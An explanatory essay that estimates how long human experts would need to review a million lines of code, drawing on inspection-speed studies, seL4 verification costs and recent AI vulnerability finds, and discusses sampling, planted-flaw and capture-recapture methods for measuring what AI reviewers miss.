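Researchers have timed many people reviewing a few hundred lines of code, but nobody has timed a person reviewing a million. The human time for the whole review can therefore be estimated from measured reading speeds instead of one engineer's judgment. This baseline is still an estimate because it assumes that people could keep up the same speed and care for years.

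### How fast people can review code

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM inspected code. About four people studied the code separately, then met while one of them explained it step by step and the others looked for errors. For systems software, such as operating systems, Fagan suggested planning for 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. The insurer Aetna went about four to six times as fast on a business application, and its design and code inspections still caught 82% of all the errors found by the time the program had been in use for six months.

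Reviewers usually find fewer defects when they read code faster. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) analysed programs that professionals wrote for a training course and then reviewed themselves. Those who read faster than 200 lines an hour removed about 42–44% of the defects in their code, compared with 52–55% for those who read more slowly. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) likewise found that reviews at 200 lines an hour or less catch more than half of the defects.

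Paulk found no particular speed at which reviews suddenly get worse. Speed made no significant difference in 162 team inspections on a project with many other quality checks. So 200 lines an hour is a reasonable convention rather than a sharp cutoff.

McCann (2004), in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, gives a formula for the trade-off, using simulated data that resemble a confidential Lockheed Martin project:

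share of defects found = 1 − 0.00075 × lines read per hour

For a million lines, the formula gives these results:

| Lines per hour | Hours for one reader | Predicted share of defects found |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 11,000 | 93% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 85% |
| 400 | 2,500 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 25% |

In McCann's model, reviewing 91 lines an hour costs the least once the later cost of fixing missed defects is included. Lockheed Martin's inspectors caught a larger share of defects than Paulk's programmers, perhaps because the inspectors worked in teams while the programmers checked their own work. The Lockheed Martin shares count only defects that someone eventually discovered, so the true shares are lower.

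The bottom row may be too optimistic. CMCrossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever* recommends going no faster than 400–500 lines an hour, and concludes that anyone reading more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The company that sold the reviewing software wrote the study, which covers 2,500 reviews at Cisco.

### From 2.5 to 29 person-years

At 200 lines an hour, one person needs 5,000 hours, or 2.5 person-years, to read a million lines. If four people each read everything, the total is 20,000 hours, or 10 person-years. At $100 an hour, the review costs $500,000 with one reader and $2 million with four.

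Fagan's speeds for systems software give a much larger figure. For every 1,000 lines, a team of four spends a total of 32 hours preparing and about 27 hours in meetings, so a million lines take 29 person-years. At Aetna's speeds, the same team would need about 6.5. The estimate therefore varies more than fourfold with the type of software, even before accounting for how thorough the review should be.

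People can't review code for eight hours a day, so the review takes longer than it would at full-time hours. Fagan found that most teams became less efficient after two hours and recommended at most two two-hour sessions a day. At four hours a day and 250 working days a year, the single reader's 5,000 hours take five years.

People sometimes review this much code. In the Cisco study, 50 developers reviewed 3.2 million lines in ten months. They reviewed changes as colleagues made them, so nobody had to understand all the code as a whole. They may also have hurried, since the average review covered 1,280 lines and CMCrossroads recommends a maximum of 400.

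### The code changes in the meantime

A program that people use changes within five years. Curl, for example, is a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that developers have written or rewritten each line 4.14 times on average.

A reader who reviews 200 lines an hour for 1,000 hours a year covers 200,000 lines a year. If developers change 10% of a million-line program each year, spread evenly, and the reader rereads every line that changes after they review it, the review takes about seven years instead of five. If developers change 20% a year, the reader never finishes, because rereading changed lines takes nearly all their time once they have almost caught up.

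The owner could give the reader a frozen copy, but the list of errors would then describe a program that is up to five years old. Adding readers is a better solution. If the work can be split, twenty people could each read a different part and finish in three months.

### One long task or 5,000 short ones

At 200 lines an hour, reviewing a million lines divides into 5,000 one-hour pieces. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its other example of divisible work, a search through ten million words, is larger than this review. Curl has 660,000 words in 176,000 lines, or 3.75 words a line. At that density, ten million words would fill about 2.7 million lines of code, close to the 2.8 million lines of the Linux kernel that OpenAI's agents searched.

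If a reviewer can check each piece separately, the review is a one-hour task repeated 5,000 times. An AI system could then do the whole review even if it couldn't do any single task that takes a person more than an hour. But it would need to be reliable, since failing on half of the pieces would mean missing half of the program.

AI reviewers already split the work this way. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searches a program for security flaws. A model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A separate agent then examines each file, starting with the highest-rated.

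Splitting the review among people adds work, because someone who reads 200 lines also has to learn what the surrounding code expects those lines to do. METR's contractors seemed to need about 80 minutes to get oriented in an unfamiliar project. If each of 5,000 reviewers needed that long, the total would rise from 5,000 hours to about 11,700.

### Flaws between modules

Splitting the code works only when a reviewer can see the flaw within one piece. Some flaws come from two parts that are each reasonable but don't work together. If the program has 1,000 modules of 1,000 lines, the number of pairs is:

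1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

Checking every pair of modules for ten minutes takes 83,250 hours, or about 42 person-years, which is nearly 17 times as long as reading the code once. Some flaws arise only from three modules in combination, and there are 166 million sets of three. Checking each set for ten minutes would take nearly 14,000 person-years.

Settings can interact in the same way. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic had Claude analyse 25 projects with more than five million lines in total. Claude listed 3,842 security-related settings or features. Even if these were spread evenly across the projects, there would be about 293,000 pairs within the same project, and checking them at ten minutes each would take 24 person-years.

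One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 21 years. The program had a setting that made users prove their identity with a certificate, and another that was supposed to delay this check. When both were on, the program skipped the check without warning. A reviewer who looked at only one of the settings could easily have missed this.

Checking every pair can also be divided, since half a million people could check one pair each. The serial part is working out which pairs don't need checking. If each module exchanges data with ten others, only 5,000 pairs are connected, and checking those takes 833 hours. But someone first has to learn how the program fits together, and it is hard to pass that understanding to a colleague in pieces. That person may also rule out the wrong pair, because a flaw can connect two modules that the designers thought were unrelated.

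Finding out whether the whole design is sound may therefore take one person months, and adding people won't shorten it much.

### Memory, fatigue and turnover

The reader also has to retain that understanding. At curl's 3.75 words a line, a million lines are about six times as long as *War and Peace*. By the time the reader reaches the last module, five years have passed since they read the first. To notice a conflict between the two, they have to remember a detail of the first or have written it down, and they had no particular reason to write it down at the time.

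Giving the reader more time makes forgetting worse. At the 91 lines an hour that McCann's formula favours, reviewing a million lines takes 11 years at four hours a day. Breaks reduce fatigue within a day, but they don't relieve the boredom of reading hundreds of modules.

Reviewers also leave. If each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that a given reviewer stays for all five years is 44%, and the chance that all four members of a team stay is 4%. A replacement can read the notes but has to build most of their understanding of the code from scratch. The original programmers may be unavailable too. Of the 1,465 people who have contributed to curl, only 573 wrote code that is still in it.

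The imagined expert with unlimited time presumably never quits or gets bored. Whether they also have a perfect memory is a separate assumption, and it matters more for this task than for any in METR's tests. An expert with an ordinary memory will miss some flaws in how distant modules interact, however long they have, but giving them a perfect memory means they are no longer much like a person.

AI reviewers don't tire or resign, but they may have a similar problem with memory. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* describes a scan in which separate agents read files in parallel and a main session checked their reports. The main session could connect the parts of a flaw spread across several files only if the agents had noticed those parts.

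### What more readings would find

An expert with unlimited time could read the whole codebase again. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average. If every new inspection found 57% of the remaining defects, two would find 82%, three 92% and six more than 99%. Six inspections by a team of four would take 60 person-years, at 10 person-years per inspection.

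This estimate is too optimistic because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose that a tenth of the flaws are subtle, that each inspection has a 1% chance of catching any given subtle flaw, and that the first inspection still finds 57% of all flaws. Six inspections would then find about 90%, and nearly all the rest would be subtle. Finding half of the subtle flaws would take 69 inspections, or 690 person-years.

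An experiment that El-Emam and Laitenberger describe suggests that reviewers tend to miss the same things. Two inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four found only slightly more than two did. If each inspector independently found 35% of the defects, two would find 58% and four would find 82%.

An expert with unlimited time would probably stop rereading the code and try other methods, such as writing tests, building tools that search for known kinds of mistakes, or trying to prove that the program is correct.

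### seL4: the cost of a proof

In 2009, one team completed a proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what a precise specification requires. A computer checked each step of the proof. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long.

The project took about 25 person-years, including the design, writing the kernel, and research into new tools and methods. The team thinks it could do the same again in less than 10. That works out to 6.7 hours for each of the 7,500 verified lines, or less than 2.7 hours the second time, compared with 18 seconds a line for someone reading at 200 lines an hour.

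If the effort rose in proportion to length, verifying a million lines would take about 1,300 to 3,300 person-years. These figures may be too high, because they include writing the kernel and because AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs of open mathematical problems. Or they may be too low, because the seL4 team designed its kernel with the proof in mind and most programs would be harder to verify.

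Trustworthy Systems quotes a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for conventional high-assurance certification. At that rate, certifying a million lines would cost $1 billion and provide less assurance than a proof.

Verification found 144 bugs in the kernel, in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had found before the main verification work began. But the proof didn't cover the assembly code or the startup code, and a proof can't establish whether the specification describes what users want. Even an expert with thousands of years could honestly report only that the program matches its specification.

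For the owner of a million lines, 2.5 person-years buys one careful reading and over 1,000 person-years might buy a proof.

### The OpenBSD flaw

Ordinary reading can miss flaws like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Carlini and colleagues explain that when OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of "holes", the stretches of data that the other computer hasn't yet acknowledged. When an acknowledgement arrives, the code deletes any holes the acknowledgement fills and sometimes adds a new one to the end of the list.

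The code checked that the end of the acknowledged stretch was valid but didn't check the start. This omission was usually harmless. The code also mishandled any acknowledgement that both deleted the only hole and added a new one. It tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, which would crash the machine. Such an acknowledgement seemed impossible, because the stretch would have to start both before the hole and after all the data acknowledged so far.

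An attacker could crash the machine remotely because of how the code compared positions. It subtracted one 32-bit number from another and looked at the sign of the result. Nothing checked the start position, so an attacker could set it about two billion away from any sensible value. The subtraction then overflowed and both comparisons came out true, which led to the crash.

The flaw shows why a quick reading isn't enough. A reviewer could have noticed the missing check and reasonably decided that it did no harm, or noticed the second mistake and decided that it would never happen.

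The case doesn't show that experts couldn't find the flaw, since nobody recorded how many had studied this code or for how long. Anthropic ran its agents about 1,000 times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, and they found several dozen other problems. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. At $100 an hour, $20,000 would pay for 200 hours of an expert's time, enough to read 40,000 lines. Perhaps an expert with that time and the same instructions would have found the flaw too.

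Old flaws are turning up often enough that this one was not just a lucky find. According to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*, a Microsoft researcher and an intern used an AI tool on parts of the Linux kernel for three months and reported 59 bugs. The average bug was over eight years old, and three were over 20. But a bug's age is a poor measure of how hard it is to find, because a bug can survive either because it is subtle or because nobody has looked at the file since it was written.

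Claude Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. This flaw is better evidence in one respect, because people are known to have tested FFmpeg heavily. Much of that testing involved feeding it random video files and waiting for a crash. The flaw appears only when a single frame has 65,536 slices, while frames in real video have a handful, so random files would almost never trigger it. Carlini and colleagues write that every human reviewer of the code missed it too, but they don't say how many reviewers there were.

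A direct comparison would give experts some flawed code before anyone publishes the flaw. Anthropic could have done this in April 2026, when developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities its model had found. It could have mixed some of the affected files with others, given them to experts under a confidentiality agreement, and recorded how long they took to find the flaws. The experts would also need to search some code in which the AI had found nothing, or the test would include only flaws the AI can find.

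### What checking the reports leaves out

Experts can check whether the flaws an AI system reports are real. An AI scan of 178,000 lines of curl reported five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a minor vulnerability. Anthropic's contractors checked 198 of its model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

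Neither result shows how many flaws the AI missed. One confirmed vulnerability in curl could mean that the code is nearly clean or that the reviewer is weak. Outside researchers reported more suspected problems while curl's lead developer was still writing about the scan.

An evaluator can estimate what an AI reviewer misses without checking all the code by hand. They can have experts read a random sample, plant flaws in the code, or compare what two reviewers found.

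### Random samples

The evaluator chooses, say, 30 of the 1,000 modules at random and has four experts each read all 30. At 200 lines an hour, this takes 600 hours in total and costs $60,000 at $100 an hour. The evaluator can also measure how fast the experts read this program. If they manage only 100 lines an hour, the estimated time for one person to read the whole program rises from 5,000 hours to 10,000.

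Suppose the experts find 60 real flaws in the sample and the AI system reported 45 of them. Its detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 86%. The interval should be wider if flaws are concentrated in a few modules. The experts miss flaws too, so someone should also check the AI's other reports from the sample and count the real ones in its favour.

This method assumes that the sampled modules are typical and that the experts read them as carefully as they would read the rest. The second assumption probably fails, because people who know they are being tested and have only 30 modules to read are likely to be more careful than someone in the fourth year of a review. The extra care suits an idealized-human baseline, which is meant to represent careful work, but it makes the experts' results a poor guide to what a real five-year review would achieve.

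Rare flaws are a bigger problem. If ten of the 1,000 modules contain a severe flaw, a sample of 30 has about a one in four chance of including any of them. If a flaw involves two particular modules, the chance that both are in the sample is about one in 1,150. Sampling groups of connected modules would help, but only for connections the evaluator already knows about.

### Planted and known flaws

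An evaluator can also add flaws to the code and count how many the AI finds. If it finds 40 of 50 planted flaws, its detection rate is 80%. If it also finds 200 real flaws, the estimated total of real flaws is 200 / 0.8 = 250, so about 50 remain. With only 50 planted flaws, the 95% range for that total is about 225 to 300.

The calculation assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. They are often easier, because the person planting them has to think of them first. Few people would have invented the OpenBSD flaw, with its three separate steps. If the AI finds 80% of the planted flaws but only 40% of the real ones, the estimate is 250 when the true total is 500.

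Old flaws put back into the code are more realistic, but a model may have read about the original fix. That makes it hard to tell whether the model found the flaw or remembered it, which Carlini and colleagues give as a reason for testing on unknown flaws instead.

The security company Forescout tested its AI tool partly on known flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them* (2026). The tool examined ten pieces of networking software used in industrial and medical devices. Its 362 initial reports led to 99 confirmed vulnerabilities, including 33 of the 82 already known, a detection rate of 40% for known flaws. It did much better on memory errors than on faults in a program's logic or design, so the 40% rate does not apply equally to all kinds of flaw.

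Forescout compared the tool's 90 hours, including 80 spent on validation, with roughly nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project. The comparison is loose because the earlier project covered 14 pieces of software, only seven of which were among the ten, and because the nine months are calendar time rather than hours worked. The 90 hours also exclude building the tool.

The seL4 kernel could provide an unusually complete set of known flaws. Verification exposed 144 bugs, and when the team finished the proof, no departures from the specification remained in the 7,500 verified lines. If the team still has the old code and a list of those bugs, the share that an AI reviewer found would be close to a true detection rate. That rate would be for a small, carefully written kernel, though, and a model trained on the corrected version would have an advantage.

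### Overlap between reviewers

Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate without any planted flaws. Suppose that one finds 30 flaws, the other finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first one's 30, or two thirds. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all the flaws, 40 is two thirds of the total, which must be 60:

total = 30 × 40 / 20 = 60

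Together they found 50 different flaws, so about ten remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find, but not that the reviewers are equally good. If the program also has 50 flaws that neither reviewer could recognise, all three numbers stay the same and the estimate is still 60, although the true total is 110. At best, the method estimates how many flaws reviewers like these could find.

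False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If ten of the second reviewer's 40 flaws aren't real and the first reviewer didn't report them, the correct estimate is 30 × 30 / 20 = 45 instead of 60. This makes the method hard to use when outsiders can't check the findings. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes an AI system from Palo Alto Networks that reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 85 matched anything in public records. Such a small overlap could mean that a huge number of flaws remain, that the system looks for different kinds of flaw from other reviewers, or that many of its findings are wrong. The company hadn't named any of the affected projects, so outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right.

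Researchers disagree about whether two reviewers are enough. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 situations, each with 30 defects and 1,000 inspections, and varied the skill of the inspectors and the difficulty of the defects. They recommend a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers:

total = (30 + 1) × (40 + 1) / (20 + 1) − 1 = 59.5

They judged the formula mainly by whether it led to the right decision about inspecting the code again, which doesn't require a precise total. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the formula puts the total at 24, so the inspection seems to have caught 83% of the defects when it really caught 67%. If the organisation requires at least 57%, both figures are high enough, and it correctly decides not to inspect again. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* looked at the accuracy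 of the totals, and found that with fewer than four inspectors every version was too inaccurate and the estimates were much too low.

For AI reviewers, independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Two copies of the same model probably have the same blind spots, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Anthropic's method gives each agent its own file to avoid duplicate findings, which leaves little overlap to measure. An evaluator who wants an overlap estimate needs a second complete review, preferably by a different model or by people.

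Forescout's figures allow a rough estimate of the total number of vulnerabilities. People had found 82 and an AI tool found 99, including 33 that people had also found. If all 82 were in the software that the tool examined, the estimated total is 82 × 99 / 33 = 246. People and the tool together had found 148, which leaves about 98 undiscovered. The tool's creators wrote its search rules from records of earlier investigations, so it probably searched for the kinds of flaw that people had already found, which would make 246 too low. But if people were better at finding logic errors and the tool was better at finding memory errors, their findings would overlap less than the estimate assumes, and 246 would be too high.
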